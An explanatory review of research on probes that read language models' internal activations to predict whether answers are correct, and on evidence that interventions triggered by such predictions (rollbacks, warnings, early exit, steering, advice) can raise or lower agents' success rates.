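# Acting on a language model's internal correctness signals: why predicting errors does not show that intervening is safe

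## What an internal correctness signal is and what can be done with it

An internal correctness signal is a number, derived from a language model's internal computation rather than the text it writes, that predicts whether the model's answer is or will be correct. Researchers usually obtain it with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as its input. They have found such signals for trivia questions, mathematics, logic puzzles and computer programs. Because the signal takes very little computation to obtain while the model runs, many researchers propose using it to stop a model that already has the right answer, retry where it is about to fail, call in a person, or push the computation towards a better answer. Whether a good prediction justifies any of these actions is a separate and harder question.

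### Where the signal comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the current vector at a position and information from earlier positions to compute an update, which it adds to that vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and the numbers the model computes along the way its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

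A model's activations don't appear in its text output. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can store them, so researchers in this field mostly work with models whose weights are public.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe in a fairly typical way. Di Cicco gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with 36 layers, 444 programming tasks and stored the 2,560 numbers of the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. The model then wrote its program, and Di Cicco ran the task's unit tests and labelled the attempt as a pass or a fail. The last step was to fit a logistic regression, which in its basic form is

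p(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the stored vector, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Fitting means searching for the w and b that make p high on the passes and low on the fails. (Di Cicco first rescaled and compressed the vectors, which changes little in the principle.) The language model itself stays as it was. A probe of this kind can only take a weighted sum of the activations, so when it succeeds, the information was already there in a simple form.

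With 2,560 numbers and only 444 tasks, a probe can fit its training data almost perfectly by chance. Di Cicco therefore trained the probe on 80% of the tasks, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this over 50 random splits, using only the training tasks to choose the layer each time.

The usual score for such a test is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve; some papers write AUC). It is the chance that the probe gives a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen task that the model failed than to a randomly chosen task that it passed, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Di Cicco's probe reached 0.881. Prompt length explains some of this, since it gives 0.657 on its own. After Di Cicco subtracted from each activation the part that prompt length could linearly predict, the probe still reached 0.842.

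### Before, during and after the answer

The idea goes back to Kadavath and colleagues, who trained such a predictor in 2022, and to Azaria and Mitchell, who trained classifiers in 2023 to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Later work differs mainly in when the probe reads the activations.

A probe can read the signal as early as the end of the question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested an even simpler probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the activations over the questions a model got right, subtracted the average over those it got wrong, and used the result as the direction of correctness. A new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the probe's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83, compared with 0.50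 to 0.64 when the models were asked to state their confidence as a percentage.

A second comparison is less flattering. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a predictor on the text of the questions alone, with no access to the model's activations, and on TriviaQA it beat the probe for five of the six models. Hard questions are often recognisable as hard from the outside. The probe did pull ahead of the text-only predictor for all six models on questions about cities and about birth years, although it had trained only on trivia, so it does carry something about the particular model. (On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was close to guessing, an early sign of how probes can fail on new data.)

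More activations are available once the model starts generating. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer and often reach several intermediate answers. They split the working into passages at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another model label the intermediate answer in each passage as right or wrong, and trained a probe on the activations at the end of each passage to predict that label. The probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.7, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a mathematics competition.

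A similar result holds for coding agents, which edit and test a codebase over dozens of steps. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) predicted with an AUROC of up to 0.83 whether the current code would pass its tests. Predictions about the code 25 steps later were still slightly better than chance.

*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe classifies answers as right or wrong more accurately when it reads the model later in its working. The test sets consisted of mathematics problems, and half the answers were right. Before the model generated its first token, the probe classified 60% to 76.4% of cases correctly. Reading later brought no significant improvement in two of the six combinations of model and dataset.

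In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained the same type of probe to predict whether a program is correct, once at the end of the problem description and once at the last token of the finished code. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the AUROC rose from 0.720 to 0.864. For Qwen3-Coder-30B it rose only from 0.891 to 0.895, so the finished program barely helped. Even with the code complete, the Qwen3-Coder probe ranked a correct program above an incorrect one for the same problem just 62% of the time. For this model, the probe largely recognizes problems on which the model tends to fail.

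### From a score to an alarm

The AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, but a system that acts on the signal must use a particular one. A trigger is a rule, usually a threshold on the signal, that sets off an intervention. An intervention is any action that somebody takes because the trigger fired.

Suppose a probe like Di Cicco's has a threshold that flags 80% of the failures and 20% of the passes, which is about what an AUROC of 0.88 allows. The model passed 178 of the 444 tasks on its first attempt and failed 266. The counts below are calculated from those totals and the two assumed rates.

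| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program would fail | 213 | 53 | 266 |
| Program would pass | 36 | 142 | 178 |

The 36 cases in the lower left are false alarms, where the trigger fires although the model would have got the task right. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more failures. How much false alarms matter also depends on the base failure rate, the share of tasks that fail when nobody intervenes. Here it is 60%, and about one alarm in seven is false. If the model failed only one task in ten, the same probe with the same threshold would have the same AUROC but would raise about 36 correct alarms and 80 false ones.

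Many triggers also treat the probe's output as a probability ("exit when the answer is 90% likely to be right"). This requires the probe to be calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the answers it rates at 90%, nine in ten should be correct. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the cases would stay in the same order. The common measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins and averages the gaps between each bin's mean predicted probability and its actual share of correct answers, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. Zhang and colleagues found expected calibration errors between 0.01 and 0.14 on the kind of problem each probe had trained on, with 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset at 0.10 or less. These errors are small enough to make a probability threshold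 meaningful, at least on familiar problems.

### What a probe adds to the model's own confidence

The model already assigns a probability to each token it writes, and low probabilities often go with mistakes. This output confidence is easier to obtain than a probe's prediction, so a probe that only recovers it from an earlier layer is unnecessary.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much a probe's signal overlaps with the model's output confidence. The probe's target was the loss on single tokens, which measures how improbable the model rated the token that actually came next. This is a narrower notion of error than a wrong answer, and Carmichael makes no claim about the correctness of reasoning. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss was 0.514. It fell to 0.289 after controlling for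 output confidence and the overall size of the activations. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%. The remaining correlation also varied between models of the same size, from 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 3B to 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Carmichael then measured what share of all errors the probe catches and confidence misses, if each may flag 20% of the cases. On three question-answering datasets, the share was mostly between 10.9% and 13.4%. But flagging a random 20% of cases would also catch about 20% of the errors that confidence missed. For GPT-2's token errors, Carmichael calculated that random flagging would catch 13.0%, compared with the probe's 14.9%. There is no such baseline for the question-answering datasets, so the results there cannot count as evidence that the probe contributes much.

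The probe does better on whole answers. Campos and colleagues asked each model whether its own program was correct and took the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC was 0.759 with this confidence score and 0.878 with a probe. For gpt-oss, it was 0.696 and 0.859. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from about a thousand labelled programs, while the confidence score needs no labels. Unlike Carmichael, they also did not subtract the overlap. Still, a gap this large probably reflects extra information about which tasks a model will fail. Anyone who plans to use a probe should first measure output confidence on the same cases, since every run already provides it.

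### What people propose to do with it

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues name early stopping, fallback mechanisms and human review as uses for their signal, and Campos and colleagues suggest that it could decide which programs deserve a proper test. Across the field the proposals come to these:

- Early exit ends the model's reasoning before it would end by itself, once the probe rates the current answer as probably right, and uses that answer.
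- A retry makes the model try again after a predicted failure, or has it write several answers and keeps the one with the best score, a use for which Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, built a probe-like verifier.
- Abandoning a run saves the cost of finishing work that will probably fail.
- Withholding replaces a doubtful answer with no answer.
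- Escalation passes the flagged case to a stronger model or to a person.
- Rerouting applies to models that contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token; the intervention changes which ones.
- Activation steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, often the very direction that the probe found, in the hope of moving the computation towards states that go with correct answers.
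- Gating restricts the steering to cases where the trigger fires.

Escalation changes only what happens to the model's answer, not the computation that produces it, whereas steering changes the model's activations, in many designs including the ones the probe reads.

### The missing half of the record

Every AUROC above comes from runs in which nobody intervened. The researchers let the model finish, noted whether the answer was right, and then checked whether the probe would have predicted it. These runs record only the outcome without intervention. Judging an intervention also requires the outcome with it on the same cases, because its effect is the difference between the two.

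Di Cicco's experiment also provides some data on what retrying achieves. After each failed first attempt, the model received its own code and the error message and could try again up to four times. Only 20 of the 266 failures (7.5%) ever ended in a working program, so even a trigger that flagged exactly those 266 would have led to few fixes. The experiment recorded no second attempts at the 178 tasks the model passed the first time, so these data can't show how many correct programs would have been broken by a retry after a false alarm.

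The gap between predicting and improving is even wider with steering. Silva and colleagues point out that their probes show which properties of a program can be read from the activations, but not whether the agent uses that information to choose its next edit. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that a linear probe could decode correctness, but steering along the directions found did not consistently improve the reasoning, even when the vectors had been optimised for correct final answers.

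So the probe's accuracy does not measure how many failures each of these actions would turn into successes, or how many successes it would turn into failures.

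## How acting on an accurate prediction can lower the success rate

A probe predicts only what will happen without an intervention, but the decision to intervene depends on what the intervention would change. If a model would fail a task with or without a warning, even a perfect prediction doesn't help. A warning can also cause a model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have given the right one. If that happens often enough, a system with an accurate detector solves fewer tasks than the same system without it.

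### Which actions need more than a forecast

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig et al., 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella does not affect the weather. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether the dance causes rain, and even an excellent forecast of dry weather does not help with that.

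When a system withholds an answer, the user gets none regardless of what the model would have done next, so a calibrated probability of error and a judgment of how bad a wrong answer and a missing answer would be are almost enough to decide when to withhold. Escalation also requires knowing how often the stronger model or the person gets the flagged cases right, which anyone can measure without changing the first model. Early exit, which stops the model's reasoning before it finishes, requires somewhat more information because the probe estimates whether the current answer is right, but the result also depends on how further reasoning would have changed that answer.

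Retries, warnings, rerouting and steering change what the model computes next, so deciding whether to use them requires knowing how the model will respond, as well as how likely it is to be wrong.

Medical researchers encountered this problem earlier. *From algorithms to action* discusses models that predict how cancer patients will fare. Such a model assumes that doctors keep making the same treatment decisions as before, so its accuracy is little evidence that a new treatment policy based on it would work. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* discusses how a model can even do harm and still look accurate. The same could easily happen in an agent system. If the system abandons every run with a high predicted risk, all those runs fail, and the predictor looks excellent in the log.

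*Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) uses four marketing terms to group a subscription service's customers by how they respond when the company contacts them. "Lost causes" leave whether or not they are contacted, "persuadables" stay only if contacted, "sure things" stay either way, and "sleeping dogs" leave only if contacted. A model that predicts who will leave cannot separate the lost causes from the persuadables, since both leave if the company does nothing.

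*Segment Discovery* (2024) describes a company that used a model to score customers by how likely they were to stay, and sent a promotional message to those with scores below 0.391. A randomised experiment then found that the message made almost no difference to customers with scores above 0.6 and tended to make those with low scores less likely to stay, so the company had been contacting the customers whom the message harmed most.

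An agent may not need help even when an error is correctly detected. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents on web and desktop tasks, and found that the agents had repaired 725 of the errors unaided. The researchers therefore built a predictor of self-recovery and propose intervening where recovery is unlikely. This should avoid some needless interruptions, but the predictor only forecasts what happens without help. A hint may also be useless for an error that the agent can't repair by itself.

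There is still a case for acting on predictions alone. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) reviews evidence that targeting interventions by predicted outcome can work well, sometimes better than targeting them by estimated effect. Effects are hard to estimate from limited data, and noisy estimates lead to bad decisions. Predicted outcomes are most useful for targeting when they are informative about effects. This is plausible for language models up to a point, because an intervention can rescue only a run that would otherwise fail. But someone has to check that the cases with the highest predicted risk are also the ones that benefit, which takes at least one experiment with the intervention switched on.

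### The break-even failure rate

Suppose someone runs the same N tasks with and without an intervention. Without it, a share p of the tasks fail, which is the base failure rate. Of the would-be failures, a share r succeed under the intervention (the recovery rate), and of the would-be successes, a share d fail under it (the disruption rate). The intervention therefore adds N·p·r successes and removes N·(1 − p)·d. Dividing by N gives the change in the success rate:

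change = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is the form in which Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write it. The change is positive when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p·(r + d) > d, so the intervention helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. If the recovery and disruption rates are equal, the intervention breaks even when half the tasks would fail without it. If the disruption rate is three times the recovery rate, more than three-quarters of the tasks would have to fail without the intervention for it to raise the success rate.

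The recovery rate is the share of failures that the trigger flags, multiplied by the share of flagged failures that the action rescues. The disruption rate is the share of successes that the trigger flags by mistake, multiplied by the share of those that the action breaks. The quality of the detector therefore enters the formula only as one factor in each rate.

A hypothetical detector, run on 1,000 tasks, flags 90% of the failures and 10% of the successes, which is better than most of the probes described so far. If intervening turns 15% of the flagged failures into successes and 50% of the flagged successes into failures, the recovery rate is 0.9 × 0.15 = 13.5% and the disruption rate is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%.

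| Base failure rate | Failures flagged | Failures rescued | Successes flagged | Successes broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 27 | 80 | 40 | −13 |
| 60% | 540 | 81 | 40 | 20 | +61 |

The break-even rate is 0.05 / 0.185, or about 27%. Both rows use the same detector and intervention and differ only in task difficulty. So an intervention that raises the success rate when a team tests it on hard problems could lower the rate when the team deploys it on ordinary ones, even if the detector works as well as before.

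The same numbers also show where a threshold should be. Each flagged failure is worth 0.15 of a success on average, and each flagged success costs 0.5. To break even, at least 0.5 / 0.65 = 77% of the flagged cases must be ones that would have failed. In the first row this share is 69% and in the second it is 93%. With a calibrated probe, one would therefore intervene only where the predicted risk is above 77%, although 50% might look like the natural choice. (This assumes that the action works equally well at every level of risk. If the riskiest cases are mostly lost causes, there may be no threshold at which it pays.)

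A better detector helps. If the false alarm rate in the first row fell from 10% to 5%, the intervention would break 20 successes, for a net gain of 7. With a perfect detector, it would break none and rescue 30, raising the success rate by three percentage points, which is the most that this intervention can achieve.

In the example, each task is checked once, but many agents are checked at every step. With a false-alarm rate of 10% per step, a successful run of five steps has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm if the steps are independent.

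### An accurate critic and three agents

Vasudev and colleagues at the AI company Writer measured these effects on agents that answer questions and carry out tasks in several steps. Their detector is a critic that reads text, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters fine-tuned on 7,636 steps from recorded runs. They labelled each step by whether its run eventually succeeded. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on runs from 21 tasks it had not trained on.

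This critic has no access to the agent's activations, but the experiment is still relevant to probes. The agent receives only an interruption, which is the same whether a critic or a probe triggers it, so a probe that fired at the same moments would have produced the same results. A probe might fire at better moments, though, and the experiment doesn't apply to actions such as steering, which change the activations directly.

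The system intervened when the critic's predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, up to three times per run. Vasudev and colleagues tested two kinds of intervention. In a rollback, the system undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. In a warning, the system left the action in place and told the agent that it was likely to fail and should reconsider its approach. They tested both with the critic's raw scores and again after rescaling the scores to improve their calibration.

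They used 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several articles; 30 tasks from GAIA, which involve web searches and other tools; and 202 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. The critic had trained on runs from the first two benchmarks but none from ALFWorld. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over repeated runs. In the last two columns, the first figure is for raw scores and the second for rescaled ones.

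| Benchmark | Agent | No intervention | Rollback | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 / 54.7 | 51.3 / 49.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 / 68.7 | 67.3 / 66.7 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 / 38.5 | 34.7 / 36.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 / 12.2 | 8.9 / 10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 / 27.8 | 23.3 / 31.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 / 16.7 | 12.2 / 14.4 |
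| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 / 6.9 | 8.6 / 7.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 / 15.0 | 15.3 / 13.4 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 / 15.8 | 15.3 / 16.5 |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, 23 of the 24 combinations did worse than the plain agent and none did better. MiniMax-M2.1 had the largest losses, including the 26-point fall under rollback on HotPotQA that Vasudev and colleagues report in their abstract. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that their experiment can reliably detect changes of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. By that standard, the harm is clear for MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA and GAIA, and for Qwen-3-8B with warnings on HotPotQA. It is not clear for GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA, and none of the ALFWorld changes, up or down, is large enough to detect reliably.

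The frequency of the critic's interventions does not explain the difference between agents. With raw scores, it intervened 2.4 times per task for Qwen, 2.5 for GLM and 2.8 for MiniMax. Yet under rollback on HotPotQA, Qwen lost 3.7 points, GLM lost nothing and MiniMax lost 26. MiniMax often got stuck in a loop of rollbacks until it ran out of steps, and the share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

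### How the interruptions did their damage

Vasudev and colleagues report the results for each question in one of the Qwen runs on HotPotQA. The plain agent got 58 of the 100 right. With the intervention, it lost 11 of those (a disruption rate of 19%) and gained 7 of the other 42 (a recovery rate of 17%), for a total of 54. At those rates, the intervention would break even if the plain agent failed on 53% of questions, but it failed on only 42%.

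In one of their examples, the agent had to name the star of the television series *Roseanne* who appears in the film *Scream 2*. It had the right name, Laurie Metcalf, at its first step. The critic interrupted, the agent started a search, the search triggered another interruption, and the run ended without an answer. In another example, the agent had to determine whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums. It first chose Carter, which was wrong, but three interruptions led it to do some research, and it then answered correctly. In both cases the interruptions signaled only that something might be wrong, and the agent responded by doing more work.

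All the disruptions on HotPotQA affected questions that the plain agent had answered correctly within its first two steps (steps 0 and 1), so Vasudev and colleagues recommend against intervening that early. This is weak evidence for the recommendation, because most correct answers on HotPotQA may come that early anyway. In a more direct test, they allowed rollbacks only after step 5, and Qwen got 53% right, still below the plain agent's 57%. On ALFWorld, the same rule left Qwen with 4.3%, below both the plain agent (5.8%) and the ordinary rollback (6.9% or 7.9%). Waiting may therefore limit the damage where the agent usually succeeds, but it can also remove the benefit where the agent usually fails.

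Changing the threshold did not make the intervention helpful either. At thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, Qwen's success rates on HotPotQA were 51, 43, 51, 54, 52 and 48%, all below 57%. The differences between neighbouring thresholds are probably noise, so 0.7 isn't necessarily the best choice.

More detailed feedback had mixed results. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with a short explanation, written by the agent's own model, that referred to the task and the suspect action. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the plain agent's rate, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

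### How much the quality of the trigger matters

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how an agent copes with being interrupted. Their main evidence compares the critic with random triggers. Qwen got 57.0% of the HotPotQA questions right without any intervention, 51.0% when the critic triggered rollbacks, and 49.0% when rollbacks came at random moments at the same rate. On these figures, the critic's choice of moments avoids only a quarter of the harm that random rollbacks cause.

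The 51.0% figure is doubtful, though. In the main experiment, the same agent got 54.7% with the same critic, action and threshold, and the lowest of its three runs was 54%. If 54.7% is correct, the critic's triggers do about 70% less harm than random ones.

The critic also raised far more false alarms than one would expect from its AUROC, which was 0.98 for the Qwen agent. In the Qwen run described above, 78 of the 100 questions had three interventions. Only 42 would have failed without intervention, so at least 36 of the 58 that would have succeeded were interrupted three times. The first interruption came before anything had disturbed the run, so the false-alarm rate was at least 62% per question. An AUROC computed over single steps does not measure how often a score will cross a fixed threshold at least once in a run, and it may also be higher on 21 test tasks than it would be on 100.

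A calculation by Vasudev and colleagues separates the two factors better. It assumes perfect foresight, so that rollbacks on HotPotQA take place only in runs that would otherwise fail. They compared this with a system that runs the agent twice and always picks the better result. The gains are in percentage points over the plain agent.

| Agent | Actual rollback | Rollback with perfect prediction | Best of two runs with perfect choice |
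|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | −2.3 | +7.7 | +11.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | −1.6 | +4.7 | +6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | −25.5 | +4.0 | +11.0 |

Compared with the actual critic, perfect prediction would raise the success rate by 10 points for Qwen and nearly 30 for MiniMax. A better trigger therefore matters a great deal, mainly because it would prevent interruptions that do damage. Compared with not interrupting at all, even perfect prediction would raise the success rate by at most 8 points. Vasudev and colleagues are right that a high AUROC does not make an intervention safe, but their data don't show that better triggers would be of little use.

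### What the pilot forecast

The break-even formula is always correct on the data used to calculate its rates. The term p·r is the number of recoveries divided by N, and (1 − p)·d is the number of disruptions divided by N, so the condition p > d/(r + d) is equivalent to recoveries outnumbering disruptions. Vasudev and colleagues report that their framework correctly predicts the direction of the effect across all their experiments, but this result was guaranteed wherever the rates and the effect came from the same runs. Testing the formula requires calculating the rates from one set of runs and measuring the effect on another.

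In one such test, they ran a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, and the plain Qwen agent failed about 89% of the time. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, which puts the break-even failure rate at 82%. Because the agent's failure rate was higher than that, they forecast that intervening would help. In the full run on 202 tasks, all four versions of the intervention raised Qwen's success rate, by 1.1 to 2.8 points.

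The direction was right, but the pilot was too small to establish it. An agent that succeeds 11% of the time solves about five of 50 tasks per run, and only those five can be used to estimate the disruption rate. The published percentages are consistent with three runs of the 50 tasks, in which the intervention turned 9 of 16 successes into failures and 16 of 134 failures into successes. A 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 16 is 30% to 80%. Even ignoring uncertainty in the recovery rate, that interval allows any break-even rate between 71% and 87%. An intervention with no effect would produce at least 16 recoveries among 25 changed outcomes about 11% of the time.

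The forecast also overestimated the gain. The plain agent failed 94% of the tasks in the full run, more than in the pilot. At that failure rate, the pilot's recovery and disruption rates imply a gain of about 8 percentage points. Rollback, the action the researchers recommend the pilot for, raised the success rate by 1.1 points with rescaled scores and 2.1 points with raw scores.

Even the best result on ALFWorld, a gain of 2.8 points from warnings with raw scores, is uncertain. Vasudev and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.014 for this gain. They tested four versions, and the correction they describe for multiple tests would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125. If 0.014 is uncorrected, like the p-values in the paper's tables, the gain narrowly misses that threshold. Vasudev and colleagues treat it as an indication of direction, not a precise estimate.

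Some of the paper's counts also conflict with its success rates. An appendix lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM-4.7 across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would be a large gain, but GLM's success rates on both benchmarks fell or stayed level. The success rates of the individual runs match the averages in the main results almost exactly, so the success rates are a safer basis for conclusions than the counts.

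The finding that still holds is MiniMax-M2.1's large drop in success rate, which appears in every run and under every version of the intervention on two benchmarks. This case is enough to refute the assumption that intervening is harmless if the detector is accurate. There is much weaker evidence that the 50-task pilot can predict whether an intervention will help.

### Outcomes that change without any intervention

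Variation between runs also complicates this comparison, as it does in every study of this kind. Agents often succeed on a task in one run and fail in the next even when nothing has changed. When there is an intervention between the two runs, this variation looks like a helpful or harmful effect of the intervention.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so the outcome varied for 37% of the tasks. A stronger agent solved 63.5% on average, but its outcomes still varied on 27%.

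Much of this variation comes from sampling, the random choice of each token. But runs still varied when Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Rounding errors and the way servers process requests in batches can still change which token is most probable when the top candidates are close. On one task, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent searched one file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

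In another set of experiments, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in agents' scores to run-to-run noise, even after excluding runs that were not genuine attempts.

Noise of this kind inflates both the recovery rate and the disruption rate. Suppose an agent has a chance a of solving a particular task and the intervention does nothing. The chance that the agent fails without the intervention and succeeds with it is (1 − a)·a, and the chance of the reverse is the same. The two cancel in the net effect, but the first still counts as a recovery and the second as a disruption. If the agent has a one-half chance of solving every task, an intervention with no effect has a recovery rate of 50% and a disruption rate of 50%.

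The best-of-two figures from Vasudev and colleagues show how serious this is. A second plain run of Qwen on HotPotQA can add 11 points to the first only if it solves 11 of 100 questions that the first got wrong. Both runs have about the same success rate, so the second should also fail about 11 questions that the first got right. Measured like an intervention, a plain rerun thus has a recovery rate of 11/43, or 26%, and a disruption rate of 11/57, or 19%. The actual rollback had 17% and 19% in the run with published counts. So all of those disruptions, and all of those recoveries, could be chance. (Another table in the paper puts the best-of-two gain for Qwen at 5.3 points, which would make chance responsible for roughly half of the disruptions.)

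This also makes it risky to apply the two rates to tasks of a different difficulty. For an intervention that does nothing, the break-even rate always equals the base failure rate of the test tasks, here 43%. Applying the rates of 26% and 19% to a benchmark where the agent fails 89% of the time would forecast a gain of about 21 points from an intervention that does nothing. Vasudev and colleagues warn that a pilot should use the same kind of tasks as the deployment, but their own pilot tasks were easier than the full set, so the problem can appear within one benchmark.

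Running both versions on the same tasks is still worthwhile because it can remove much of the noise that comes from which questions are in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this from the noise between repeated answers to the same question, which remains but can be reduced by running each task several times with each version. Two sets of runs without the intervention also provide the missing baseline, since only the recoveries and disruptions beyond those between these two sets are due to the intervention.

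### The same monitor with better advice

Mid-run interventions can help even when the trigger is crude. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, used fixed rules to monitor agents that repair software. A rule is triggered when, for example, an agent repeats an action in a loop or edits code before locating the bug. In one version, the agent then received a prewritten message for the rule that was triggered. In another, a stronger language model read the recent steps and advised the agent what to do next. The table gives the results on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of software problems, with the numbers of tasks rescued and broken in brackets.

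| Agent | Success rate without intervention | Prewritten messages | Advice from a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | +3.2 points (25 / 16) | +12.3 points (33 / 2) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13.2% | +5.8 points (28 / 13) | +15.2 points (38 / 2) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | +1.7 points (15 / 15) | +5.5 points (21 / 7) |

The monitor barely distinguishes good runs from bad ones. It triggered advice in 94% of the first two agents' runs and 83% of the third's. Intervening this often did little damage because the advice rarely broke a run that was going well. In the HotPotQA result, by contrast, an apparently accurate critic triggered an uninformative interruption. The two studies are not a controlled comparison, because their tasks also differ. But within Liu and colleagues' experiment, the monitor's rules stay the same, and the content of the message accounts for most of the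 difference in results.

Part of the gain probably comes from the stronger model's own ability to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues did not test how many tasks it would have solved by itself, which matters when choosing between advice and escalation. They also tested SAGE, an earlier method in which the same stronger model reads a complete run and writes a new plan for a second attempt. SAGE lowered the success rate for two of the three agents. In one case, the plan sent the agent to a file that did not exist, and the agent produced no fix for a task it had solved by itself.

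Liu and colleagues checked for noise by running the plain agents twice at temperature 0. The two runs disagreed on 12 to 20% of the tasks. On the tasks where they agreed, the advice still gained 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points, so most of its benefit is probably real. The prewritten messages gained 0.5, 3.8 and 0.0 points on those tasks, which suggests that much of their apparent benefit was luck.

The very low number of broken tasks is harder to explain. Plain reruns of DeepSeek-V3 changed the outcome on about 42 of 264 tasks, so one would expect chance alone to turn more than two of the agent's successes into failures. The advice may have made lucky successes reliable, or the low count may itself be due to chance. Liu and colleagues recommend repeated paired runs for future work, to estimate how an intervention changes each task's probability of success.

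## Stopping a model's reasoning early

A reasoning model often reaches its final answer long before it stops writing, and whoever runs it pays for the extra tokens. Early exit is mainly meant to save this computation, not to correct mistakes, so a good early-exit rule saves many tokens and turns few right answers into wrong ones.

### Asking for a provisional answer

The software pauses the model partway through its reasoning and copies the text so far. In the copy, it closes the reasoning and adds "Final answer:", and the model completes the line with a provisional answer. The software then applies a stopping rule based on a signal, such as the probability the model gave to the answer's tokens, the answer's agreement with the previous provisional answer, or a probe's prediction from the model's activations. If the signal is above a threshold, the software returns the provisional answer.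 Otherwise, it discards the copy, and the model resumes reasoning where it paused.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, describe how this works on a school problem. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the model has to work out Allen's age ten years from now. Allen is 99, so the right answer is 109. Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, reasoned for 1,060 tokens and gave these provisional answers along the way:

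| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

Stopping after 512 tokens gives the right answer with about half the computation, but stopping after 256 gives a wrong one. A rule that stops the model once it gives the same answer twice in a row would stop it after 128 tokens and return 99, Allen's present age.

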